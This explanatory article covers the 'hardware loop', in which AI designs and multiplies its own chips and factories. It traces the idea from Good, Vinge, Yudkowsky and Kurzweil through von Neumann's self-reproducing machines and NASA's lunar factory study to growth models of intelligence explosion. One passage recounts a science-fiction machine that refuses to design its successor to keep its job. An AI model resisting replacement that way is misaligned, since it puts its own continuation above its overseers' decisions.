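# Self-replicating computer hardware and the singularity as a self-accelerating loop

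## What is the hardware loop, and where did the idea come from?

The hardware loop is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence improves and multiplies the computer hardware it runs on. If AI systems could design better chips and control robots that build the factories to make them, each round of work would leave more computing power for the next, and a more capable AI to use it. Researchers and science-fiction writers have discussed versions of this idea since the 1960s, often under the name "technological singularity". Nobody has built the whole loop, and people still do a large part of the work at every stage.

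One round of the loop would start, roughly, with an AI system designing a chip, a piece of silicon at most a few centimetres across that carries billions of microscopic switches called transistors. The finished design then goes to a chip factory, or fab, a step engineers call tape-out. The fab makes chips in batches, printing many copies side by side on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across. Printing takes hundreds of steps, in which machines called chipmaking tools repeatedly lay down thin films of material, project the circuit pattern onto them with light and etch away whatever the pattern leaves unprotected. For the finest patterns a fab needs EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the tools for it. After printing, machines cut the wafer into chips, which go into data centres, where developers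 use thousands of them together to train a new AI system. The second round then starts with this new system, which may design chips better than the old one did.

Each round of the loop adds compute, the amount of calculation that hardware can perform. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training and running an AI system both use compute, so extra compute can go into a larger system or into more copies of an existing one. Halving the arithmetic a program needs to get the same result helps as much as doubling the number of chips, so researchers also speak of effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it.

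### Three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three loops by the kind of work that AI takes over. This is now the common way of dividing the subject. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

In the software loop, AI does the work of the researchers and engineers at AI companies. It finds better training methods, better data and better ways to use trained systems, which improves AI without changing the chips.

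In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of the semiconductor industry. Forethought's central example is AI doing all the thinking in research and development at Nvidia, which designs most AI chips; TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them; and ASML. The same number of factories then produces chips that perform more calculations per second.

In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the fabs. The fabs make more chips, which are used to train better AI. That AI designs better robots, which build more fabs.

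The hardware loop combines the chip technology loop and the chip production loop. It would probably never run alone, since Forethought expects the software loop to still be running when the other two start. But the hardware loop matters most if the software loop turns out to be weak. AI companies might automate their own research, use up the easy improvements and find progress slowing again. Further rapid gains would then have to come from hardware.

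Forethought expects automation to reach software first, chip technology second and chip production last. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own staff doing it and generate their own training data. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but the tasks are more varied and testing an idea requires a physical experiment. Much of the knowledge is also unwritten, and the specialists who pass it on to apprentices don't work at AI companies. Chip production also requires an enormous range of manual work along the whole supply chain, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

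The delays fall in the same order. Forethought estimates that training a new leading AI system takes about three months, and improvements made after training can take much less. Introducing a new chip technology into the fabs and then printing a useful stock of the new chips takes many months, and building a new fab takes years. These are delays in an industry run by people, and Forethought expects AI to shorten them. Still, they are a fair guide to how the loops would begin, and one reason to doubt that a hardware loop would start suddenly.

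The ranking is a prediction, and the paper calls the division into three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary". Delays can vary more within one loop than between two. In the chip technology loop, a fab can often start printing a new Nvidia design at once, but when ASML's researchers improve an EUV machine, the new machine has to be built and installed in a fab before it can make chips. Delays in the chip production loop vary in a similar way, since assembling the last parts of a fab takes much less time than making the machines that make the machines that make the EUV tools.

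As of late 2026, AI systems write much of the code at the companies that develop them, but people still set the research priorities, so the software loop is only partly closed.

### Better chips and more chips

Suppose a chip factory makes 100,000 chips a year. Switching to a design that is twice as fast doubles the computing power produced each year. Adding a second factory that makes the old design also doubles it. If both factories make the faster design, yearly output is four times the original, because the two gains multiply.

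Making better chips and making more chips require different things, though. A better chip takes ideas and experiments, and ideas are easy to copy. Once engineers at one fab know how to make the chip, engineers at other fabs can learn. Each additional fab needs its own land, tools, electricity, chemicals and many workers or robots. An AI system that could only think might therefore improve chips a lot while doing little to increase their number, at least until capable robots arrived.

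Hardware improvements also spread more slowly than software improvements. A company can use a better training method immediately on every chip it already owns, but it benefits from a better chip design only as fast as fabs can make replacements. This links the two halves of the hardware loop, because more fabs would also spread each new design faster.

### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that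 man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Good offered no blueprint for the hardware and said that he would not discuss transistors, but he expected the machine to be "ultraparallel". He thought large computers would surely reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, and that computers might become perhaps a million times faster than the brain. The cortex, however, has some five billion neurons (his figure) working in parallel, and he judged that a machine would need a similar arrangement. He proposed a huge artificial neural network, its elements perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters. He estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron.

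Good's argument for the intelligence explosion rests on design alone. He did not ask who would manufacture the better machines or how long that would take. He came closest when replying to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". In present terms, he described the software and chip technology loops without separating them, and left out chip production. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, which did not happen.

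Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave hardware a much larger role. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four routes to intelligence beyond the human level: AI itself, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, mainly because of that trend, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

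Vinge reported that participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about how much hardware it would take to match the human brain. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. The majority expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers could be short by a factor of ten billion.

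Vinge also described how the process might fail. If the brain was that far ahead of computers, he wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because of "our inability to automate the complexity of the design work" that the trend required. The world would have very powerful machines but no way to improve them further. This passage comes closer to the hardware loop than anything in Good. In Vinge's account, better computers lead to machine intelligence, but past a certain point building better computers also requires automated design, so a lack of progress in either hardware or automated design can stall the other.

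The purest statement of the loop came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post from 1998, Yudkowsky recalled how a sentence of Vinge's about extrapolation breaking down had decided what he would do with his life. A few months after reading it he published an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, a blog post, reproduced its central lines. Computing speed doubles every two years. More exactly, it doubles every two years *of work*. Now let the workers be AI systems that run on the computers they are improving. Two years after they reach human level, computers are twice as fast. The researchers now think twice as fast too, and they get through the next two years' worth of work in one. The following doubling takes six months,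 the one after that three, and so on. The delays add up like this:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and computing speed goes to infinity at the end of that time. The essay gives 2021 as the date for this, based on the trends of the time and a guess at the brain's processing power.

Yudkowsky had made the same argument on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, where it quickly drew objections. Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that nobody had shown computer power would go on doubling every two *subjective* years. The next day Eugene Leitl (1996) denied the starting premise. He said progress was already levelling off, with memory speeds hardly rising and the limits of printing circuits with light not far off. Leitl predicted the end too early, as chipmakers went on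 shrinking transistors for decades. Hanson's second point has held up better. It challenges Yudkowsky's assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of research, however advanced the chips.

The sum also leaves out manufacturing time. Faster researchers finish a design sooner, but they don't make a fab print wafers any faster. By the fifth doubling, the series allows six weeks for both design and manufacture, while Forethought gives many months for bringing a new chip technology into use. To keep to Yudkowsky's schedule, the fabs would have to speed up in step with the researchers.

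Yudkowsky moved away from the argument. On his website he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) he posed a thought experiment about Intel, then the leading chipmaker. He asked how much the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, and how much progress would speed up if they received computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could copy the technology inside. He said he could not answer because he did not work there, but he thought it would be badly wrong to expect engineers with 1998 computers to fall all the way back to the 1998 rate of improvement. The 1996 essay had assumed how much the speed of chip design depends on the speed of the designers' computers, which would have to be measured.

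The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the loop part of a general theory of history. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that any evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to create the next. Computers were his main example, and he cited computer-aided design, in which engineers use existing computers to develop the next generation. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

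Kurzweil saw Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as only the fifth stage in a series of computing technologies, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, though chipmakers have continued to make denser chips since then. He also said that hardware equal to a brain would be necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI.

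Behind the theory stands a small piece of mathematics, which he wrote out most cleanly in the appendix to his later book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the power of computers and W the world's knowledge of how to build them. Power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Put the first equation into the second and the solution is

W = W₀ e^(c₁c₂t)

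which is ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time that never changes. This is a self-feeding loop just like Yudkowsky's, yet it does not speed up in the same way. In Kurzweil's equations each doubling takes twice as much new knowledge as the one before, and this exactly cancels the advantage of computers that are twice as fast. In Yudkowsky's sum each doubling takes the same work as the last, and nothing cancels. Whether a real loop would accelerate depends on which of them is nearer the truth about research.

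Kurzweil believed that growth was accelerating, but in his model the additional acceleration comes from spending. Spending on computing was rising exponentially, and when he added that to his equations he got what he called double exponential growth, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially. (His assumptions do imply this, but the formula printed in the essay grows more slowly, as an exponential of t², so he seems to have made an algebra mistake.) His historical curve provides little evidence about a closed loop, because it reflects people designing computers with the help of computers, on growing budgets.

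### Three meanings of "singularity"

Writers use "singularity" to mean at least three different things, and much of the argument about it comes from confusing them.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Yudkowsky's sum has a singularity four years after AI researchers reach human level. No real stock of computers can become infinite, so any such equation must stop being true before that date. Under its assumptions, nothing inside the loop slows the growth, so whatever stops it must come from outside, such as a shortage of energy or materials.

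Vinge saw the singularity as a limit to prediction, "a point where our models must be discarded". He quoted Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of an earlier remark by his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, about technology approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered an intellect greater than ours essential. Vinge's idea does not require anything to become infinite. One machine much cleverer than any person might be enough to make the future unpredictable, even if the number of chips in the world stayed the same.

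Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean change so fast that it would look like a rupture to people living through it. He said growth rates would remain finite, "albeit extraordinarily large". He also rejected the idea that nobody can see past the singularity, because he thought people had enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life after it.

A hardware loop could bring about any one of these kinds of singularity without the others. If robots only built copies of an existing fab, and each copy made a chip that engineers already understood, the world's compute might still grow a thousandfold in a few years. That would be a singularity in Kurzweil's sense, but Vinge's models could still describe everything in the chips.

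## What does a machine need in order to copy itself?

If robots built copies of a fab, and of the mines and power stations that supply it, the robots and factories together would be a machine that copies itself. Many people have thought this impossible. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, lists the usual objections. One is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, as when a production line makes cars, which could never make a production line. Another is that a machine would need a description of itself to build a copy, and since the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

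John von Neumann answered both objections in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Arthur Burks edited the lectures after von Neumann's death and published them in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. It has three units. Given a description of any machine X, the constructor, A, picks up the parts it needs and assembles X. The copier, B, duplicates descriptions without acting on them. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order. Von Neumann wrote the description of X as φ(X) and pictured it as a long chain of rigid pieces, with a side piece standing for a one and a gap for a zero, much like the holes in a punched tape.

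Suppose the machine holds φ(X). The controller first has the copier turn the description into two. It then has the constructor build X, which uses up one of them. Finally it attaches the remaining description to X and cuts the pair loose. Nothing in these steps depends on what X is, so let X be the machine itself, A + B + C. It starts out as

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

and it produces another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C). The parent has now lost its own description and can't repeat the process, but Burks noted that having the copier make three descriptions instead of two solves this.

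The description avoids an endless regress because it covers only the constructor, the copier and the controller, not itself. The copier gives the new machine its description by duplicating the chain link by link, without interpreting it. The same chain therefore serves both as instructions and as data to copy. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this double use the key to avoiding the paradox. Living cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins and copy it for their offspring. Von Neumann gave his lectures before Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA.

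Von Neumann considered having the machine examine itself and copy what it finds, but he thought this would be much harder than copying a chain. A copier can work along a chain from one end to the other, but a machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is difficult to keep track of which ones the inspector has already listed.

The floating machine was only an informal sketch. Von Neumann began a rigorous version on an endless grid of squares, in which each square changes its state according to the states of its neighbours, but he died before finishing it. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) described the first complete working version, which Pesavento developed with Renato Nobili on a slightly extended grid. The machine's body filled 6,329 squares and its description filled 145,315. Making one copy took about 63 billion steps, which would have taken two years at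 a thousand steps a second, and the designers published without having seen their machine reproduce. Faster algorithms have since cut the time to a few minutes on a desktop computer.

### Building something better than itself

The constructor can follow any description, so a machine can build one more complex than itself. Let D be an additional device. If the machine A + B + C carries the description φ(A + B + C + D), it will build A + B + C + D and give it the description. The offspring can then reproduce, and all its descendants will have D.

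Von Neumann asked what would happen if a random error changed one element of the machine's description. An error in the plans for the constructor, copier or controller would usually leave the offspring sterile. An error in the plans for the device D would give the offspring a modified device, D′, which later generations would inherit. Evolution needs this kind of inheritance, and so would a line of machines that people or AI systems improved on purpose.

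The design does not explain where a better D comes from, though. Von Neumann said that a description of X is, on any reasonable view, as complex as X, so a machine that carries the plans for D already contains the results of all the difficult design work. In biology, improvements come very slowly, through chance errors and natural selection. In a hardware loop, AI systems would have to produce them by designing better chips and better machines for making those chips.

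Von Neumann also argued that a machine with fewer than a certain number of parts can make only things simpler than itself, while above that threshold growth in complexity can become "explosive". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts but admitted he had no good estimate. The 1995 machine uses only about 150,000 squares, including its description, though squares on a grid are hard to compare with motors and girders. Self-copying alone requires far less complexity. A growing crystal copies itself in a limited sense, and Christopher Langton later showed that a pattern on a grid can copy itself without being able to build anything else. Such simple copiers are of little use to a hardware loop, which has to build new designs as well as old ones.

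In 1964, the logician John Myhill proved that there can be an endless line of machines in which each one builds the next and can prove more theorems than its builder, according to Hein and Baxter's summary in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018). Gödel's incompleteness theorem gives an idea of how this is possible. For any consistent list of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic, there is a mechanical recipe for writing down a true statement that the axioms can't prove. A machine that reasons from such a list can follow the recipe, add the new statement to the axioms in its offspring's description, and then build the offspring. The offspring can prove everything its parent could, as well as the new statement, and can follow the same recipe to build its own offspring.

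So machines need not decline from one generation to the next, but that does not mean they get better at engineering. A machine that can prove one more theorem than its parent may be no faster and no better at designing chips, and the proof does not specify how long each generation takes.

### Closure

Von Neumann assumed that his machine would be supplied with ready-made parts. In one version he listed eight kinds: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, and devices for welding and cutting. He left the question of energy for later. He said that starting from such parts had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. The choice of parts can even make the whole problem trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that copies itself just by pushing a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot.

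Engineers use the term closure for the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a self-copying system can supply without outside help. A factory has parts closure if it can make every part of its own machines. Matter closure is broader and covers everything the factory has to do to materials, from mining ore to final assembly. A factory with energy closure generates enough power for its own construction, in a form its machines can use. Information closure means that it can direct all this work by itself. A lunar factory controlled remotely by people on Earth might have every kind of closure except this one.

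A closed system still takes in sunlight and ore from outside, but it collects them itself. It must also make enough parts, fast enough. For example, a plant that makes one bearing a day can't copy a factory containing a thousand bearings within a year.

Filling one gap in closure tends to open another. A factory that can't make bearings needs a bearing machine, and the bearing machine contains parts that were not on the original list. Whether this ever ends depends on a ratio. Suppose a design starts with N kinds of part, and making each kind calls for m new kinds on average. The new kinds call for further ones, and the list grows to

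N (1 + m + m² + …) = N / (1 − m)

provided that m is less than 1. With m at 0.5 the list doubles, and with m at 0.9 it grows tenfold. With m at 1 or above, it never ends and closure is impossible. This is why designers of self-copying machines like to use the same few parts and processes over and over again.

### The last five per cent

Suppose a factory weighs 100 tons and has 95% closure by mass. Each copy needs 5 tons of imports, so 1,000 copies need 5,000 tons. If the factory could not copy itself at all, 1,000 more factories would need 100,000 tons of imports, so 95% closure cuts imports by a factor of twenty.

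The imports needed still grow with the number of copies, so if the number of factories doubles every year, imports must double too. Going from 512 factories to 1,024 takes 2,560 tons, about as much as all the earlier doublings together. If the supplier can send only 500 tons a year, the colony can add only 100 factories a year, however many it already has, so its growth becomes linear instead of exponential.

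Mass is also a poor guide to what is missing. Suppose the computers that run the factory weigh 2 tons and the factory can make everything else. It has 98% closure by mass, but it can't make a working copy of itself without importing computers. The problem is worse in a hardware loop, because computing power is what the loop is supposed to multiply. Robots that could copy everything except chips would produce more mines, more solar panels and more robot bodies without chips to run them, and compute would grow only as fast as fabs outside the loop could supply it.

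Closure by mass makes more sense in space, where freight is the main expense and chips are light enough to send by rocket. On Earth, shipping a chip costs next to nothing, and the hard part is making it.

### NASA's factory on the Moon

One team in NASA's summer study, held at the University of Santa Clara from June to August 1980, designed a factory that would land on the Moon and copy itself out of lunar soil. The first package, or seed, would weigh 100 tons, very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and would take a year to unpack into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots would melt the ground into slabs of basalt with focused sunlight, while mining robots dug a circular pit around the disc and hauled the soil to a chemical plant, where hydrofluoric acid would help extract the useful elements. One section of the factory would turn these elements into parts, and another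 would assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would supply a nominal 1.7 megawatts.

After that the factory would produce its own weight in components every year, and so replicate in one year. The team had chosen both the one-year replication time and the 100 tons as trial values. It then estimated that replicating in a year would require between 63 and 146 tons of machinery, so the two assumptions were at least compatible. The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a more optimistic design, a 37-ton lunar installation that would copy its process plant, its machine shop and its launcher in 90 days.

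To find out how much closure lunar soil allows, Freitas and Gilbreath's team calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process per kilogram of product. The answer depends heavily on how many chemical elements the machines contain. Full closure required 45 kilograms of soil for the lunar design, which used 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a list of 84 elements based on what American industry consumed. But 14 kilograms or less was enough for 90% closure in every case the team tried. Most of the effort goes into the last few rare elements, and the team concluded that it might be cheaper to settle for 90–95% and import the rest. It called these imports "vitamin parts", because a body also needs small amounts of things it can't make.

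These figures cover only chemical elements and leave open whether the factory could make all its parts. The appendix on manufacturing, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, estimates that the seed would contain about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. The team expected that listing every part for a full check would take tens of thousands of hours of work. It argued instead that ordinary machines consist of bolts, shafts, springs, pipes and the like, and that four processes could make most of these: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour, drawing fibres from molten rock, and cutting with lasers. This argument is reasonable for parts like bolts and pipes. The casting robot would need to shape one part every 30 seconds, all year round.

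It does not extend to chips, which the appendix leaves out. The appendix puts the equipment for making electronics at 7 tons, based on a personal communication, and refers the reader elsewhere for details. The report's main table lists 3 tons. Microelectronics are also the report's first example of vitamin parts, so the team budgeted for a chip plant while suspecting that it might be better to send chips from Earth. Either weight looks far too low for making the chips that AI now runs on, since one of ASML's EUV machines weighs more than the entire seed.

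Storing the factory's instructions has become easy. The team estimated that a complete description of the seed and its site would fill 272 billion bits of memory, over a third of it for a map of the landing area. That is 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. But information closure also requires software that can run a mine, a chemical plant and a million-part assembly job without help, and somebody still has to write it.

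Later designers were more willing to start with a system that can't fully copy itself. In 2012 Philip Metzger and colleagues at NASA proposed landing about 12 tons of equipment over roughly twenty years and having people on Earth operate it. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* describes a first generation of machines that falls well short of full closure. Each new generation would make more of its own parts until imports, and eventually human operators, were no longer necessary. The model ends with anything from 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots to 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots, depending on the assumptions.

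### What people have built

Freitas and Gilbreath's team also laid out a series of increasingly difficult tests. First, a robot arm would assemble a second arm from finished parts and load its own program into it. The second arm would then have to build a third to show that it had inherited the ability. Next, the arm would also make other useful objects. Later it would get only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and finally only soil and ore.

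The best-known demonstration roughly passes the first test. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University showed a small tower of motorised cubes that bent over, picked up more cubes and stacked them into a second tower, which could do the same. The cubes came ready-made with motors, magnets and chips. The researchers kept the tower supplied with new cubes, and electricity came through the table. Hein and Baxter note that similar robots by other groups also assemble prefabricated parts. The cubes show that a machine can carry out the steps of its own assembly and pass on the instructions, but most of the difficulty of making a robot is in making the parts inside the cubes.

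RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer launched at the University of Bath, also in 2005, has the opposite strengths. It prints many of the plastic parts for another RepRap from raw plastic, but people buy the motors, metal rods and electronics and assemble the printer by hand.

In a newer demonstration, reported in 2021 by Sam Kriegman and colleagues, small clusters of frog cells swimming in a dish pushed loose cells together into piles, some of which developed into new swimming clusters. The loose cells were the ready-made parts. Von Neumann had warned that anyone who chooses parts resembling whole organisms has "killed the problem", and a frog cell, which has its own metabolism and DNA, comes close to being such a part.

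In each case, somebody else had already made the most complicated components. None of these machines makes a motor or a chip.

### One machine or a whole economy

Machines come closer to copying themselves as a group than they do individually. Cars can't build a production line, but carmakers, steelworks, toolmakers and power companies together build new ones all the time. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the machines that make all other machines are themselves part of the world's industry, so that industry, with people running it, already has parts closure. In von Neumann's design, too, the constructor, copier and controller can reproduce only together. Machine tools are a smaller example. One tool can make only a few of its own parts, but about a dozen different ones can make nearly all of each other's, as long as people guide the cutting and do the assembly.

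A hardware loop could work like this too. One factory could make motors, another chips, and a third the machines that both of them use. The network could grow even though no robot or factory in it made a copy of itself. If it ran short of steel, it could add a steelworks without reproducing everything else at the same time.

Factories can also multiply faster by working together. In the NASA team's tables, a lunar colony in which every factory builds its own copy has 512 factories after ten working years. If all the factories instead build each new one together, the colony has 12,367, because each new factory starts to help as soon as it is finished. The colony then grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 2. This is an ideal case, since it assumes that a thousand factories can build one factory a thousand times as fast.

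The drawback of a network is that its minimum size is unknown. Freitas and Gilbreath say this of a self-sufficient "machine economy", which might need a hundred factories or a large part of world industry. For advanced chips, which depend on long chains of specialised suppliers, the answer is probably nearer the second. Any figure for closure also depends on what one counts as part of the system. A robot factory that buys its motors and chips has low closure, but a country that contains the factory and all its suppliers may come close to 100%.

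For the world as a whole, the main imports are human labour and direction, which limit growth in the same way as vitamin parts. If machines did 95% of the work in an industry and people did the rest, the industry could expand twentyfold with the workforce it had before automation. Expanding it a thousandfold would take fifty times that workforce.

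## When does machines building machines speed up, and when does it only grow?

Suppose engineers achieved closure, so that machines could build copies of themselves without imports or human labour. The machines would multiply, but their growth would not necessarily accelerate. A stock that doubles every year grows at a constant rate. Growth accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Whether that happens depends largely on how much research it takes to improve the machines. Economists have equations for this, and some measurements from the chip industry to use in them.

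### Plain copying

Let K be the number of machines and s the number of copies that each machine builds per year. Then

dK/dt = sK

where dK/dt is the number of machines added per year. If s is 0.1, the stock doubles about every seven years. If s is 1, it doubles in a little over eight months, because the copies start building copies of their own straight away. A higher s shortens every doubling by the same proportion, but the doublings remain equal to each other. The tenth takes 512 times as much work as the first, and there are 512 times as many machines to do it.

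A constant growth rate can still be very high by historical standards. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically even if people still did all the research. They think automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

### Copies that are better than the originals

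Now let the machines improve the technology as well. Let A be the level of technology, for instance the number of calculations per second that a dollar's worth of chips can perform, and let L be the amount of research labour. A standard equation for progress is

dA/dt = A^(1−b) L^a

or, dividing both sides by A to get the growth rate of technology,

growth rate = L^a / A^b

The exponent a measures how much additional researchers help. With a = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. With a = 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. With b = 0, a fixed research staff improves technology by the same percentage every year. With b = 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage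 improvement shrinks.

As long as people do the research, L depends on how many of them somebody hires. In a closed loop, the researchers are AI systems that run on the chips they improve. Suppose that chips twice as good can run twice as many of these researchers, so that L is proportional to A. In suitable units L then equals A, and the growth rate becomes

A^(a−b)

This rises as technology improves if the ratio r = a/b is greater than 1. Economists call r the returns parameter, and it is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research input. If L doubles, the numerator of L^a / A^b rises by a factor of 2^a, and A has to double a/b times before the denominator catches up and growth returns to its old rate.

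Each doubling of technology takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. The table shows this for three cases, each with a first doubling of two years.

| a | b | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 times | 6.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the same | 20 years |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2,046 years |

With r = 2, each doubling is so much shorter than the last that infinitely many fit into 6.8 years, or 3.4 times the length of the first. This is a finite-time singularity. With r = 0.5, each improvement still helps produce the next and technology never stops improving, but after a few rounds progress is too slow for most people to notice.

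Yudkowsky's 1996 sum and Kurzweil's equations both have a = 1 and differ only in b, which is 0 for Yudkowsky and 1 for Kurzweil.

The value of r determines whether the loop accelerates, but not how sharply. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.25, r is again 2, but each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the whole series of doublings takes 6.3 times as long as the first.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the human population as an example of accelerating growth. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also found better ways to farm it. The acceleration ended in the twentieth century, when families began to have fewer children. Davidson and his co-authors expect every accelerating loop to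 end eventually, because r falls below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits.

### Copying and improving at once

A loop that copies its machines can accelerate even if its research is too weak to accelerate by itself. Take the last row of the table, with a = 1 and b = 2, and let the machines copy themselves as well. Better machines copy themselves faster, so the number of machines grows as dK/dt = sAK. All of them also contribute to research, so L = AK. The research equation then becomes

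dA/dt = A^(−1) × AK = K

Dividing this equation by the one for dK/dt and solving gives A = √(2K/s), apart from a starting constant that soon becomes negligible. The machines' growth rate, sA, therefore rises with the square root of their number, and each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. Research that would have needed two thousand years for ten doublings now produces runaway growth because copying adds researchers.

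The example generously assumes that old machines receive every improvement at once and that raw materials never run short. But it shows why Davidson and colleagues think the chip production loop is the most likely of the three to accelerate. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so r starts at 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. The growing effort needed to extract scarce resources is the main thing that lowers r, but they argue that innovation has historically more than made up for this.

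### What a delay changes

The infinity in the first case depends on later doublings taking days, then seconds, then even less, but real chips take time to make. Suppose every new design needs at least six months to get from the designers to the data centre. For the next six months, all AI research has to run on existing chip designs. Chips of those designs can run only a finite number of AI researchers, who can make only finite progress in that time. The following six months also start from a finite level, so the same argument applies to every later period. Technology therefore never becomes infinite at any date.

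The argument also holds for a delay of one second, as long as the delay never shrinks towards zero. If AI systems halved the delay every round, infinitely many rounds could again fit into a finite time.

Even with a fixed delay, growth can be faster than exponential. Suppose chips double in power once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and so on. They will have doubled 31 times after five years, making them about two billion times as powerful, and 1,023 times after ten. Their power would still be finite, but physical limits would stop the process long before then.

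Delays matter most in the early rounds. If each new fab takes years to build, a loop could have an r well above 1 and still look like ordinary industrial growth for a long time. In one of Forethought's scenarios, for example, all three loops start at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and speed up later, until effective compute doubles every few months or faster.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes a delay that the usual equation leaves out. If progress depends on L^a, where L is the number of researchers, enough researchers can make it as fast as anyone likes, however small a is. Trammell, who heads economics at the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of raising a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to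 find an improvement, install it and test it before looking for the next one.

In Trammell's model, either the number of researchers or the available parallelization technology can limit research. Parallelization technology is his term for tools that divide up researchers' work and combine the results, such as an accurate simulator of the factory that lets engineers test many changes side by side. If these tools improve as fast as the researchers multiply, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If they can only just keep up with ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. So an r below 1 still rules out an explosion driven by research alone, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied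 how fast these tools improve.

His argument also implies that better chips have an advantage over more chips. Many experiments consist of computations that must run one after another. With more chips, researchers can run more experiments at the same time, but to finish any one of them sooner they need faster chips or some other technical advance.

### How hard is it to improve chips?

The best-known evidence on r for chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In a 2017 working paper with the same title, they divided the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have paid for. Between 1971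 and 2014 this number rose by a factor of 18, while density kept doubling about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year.

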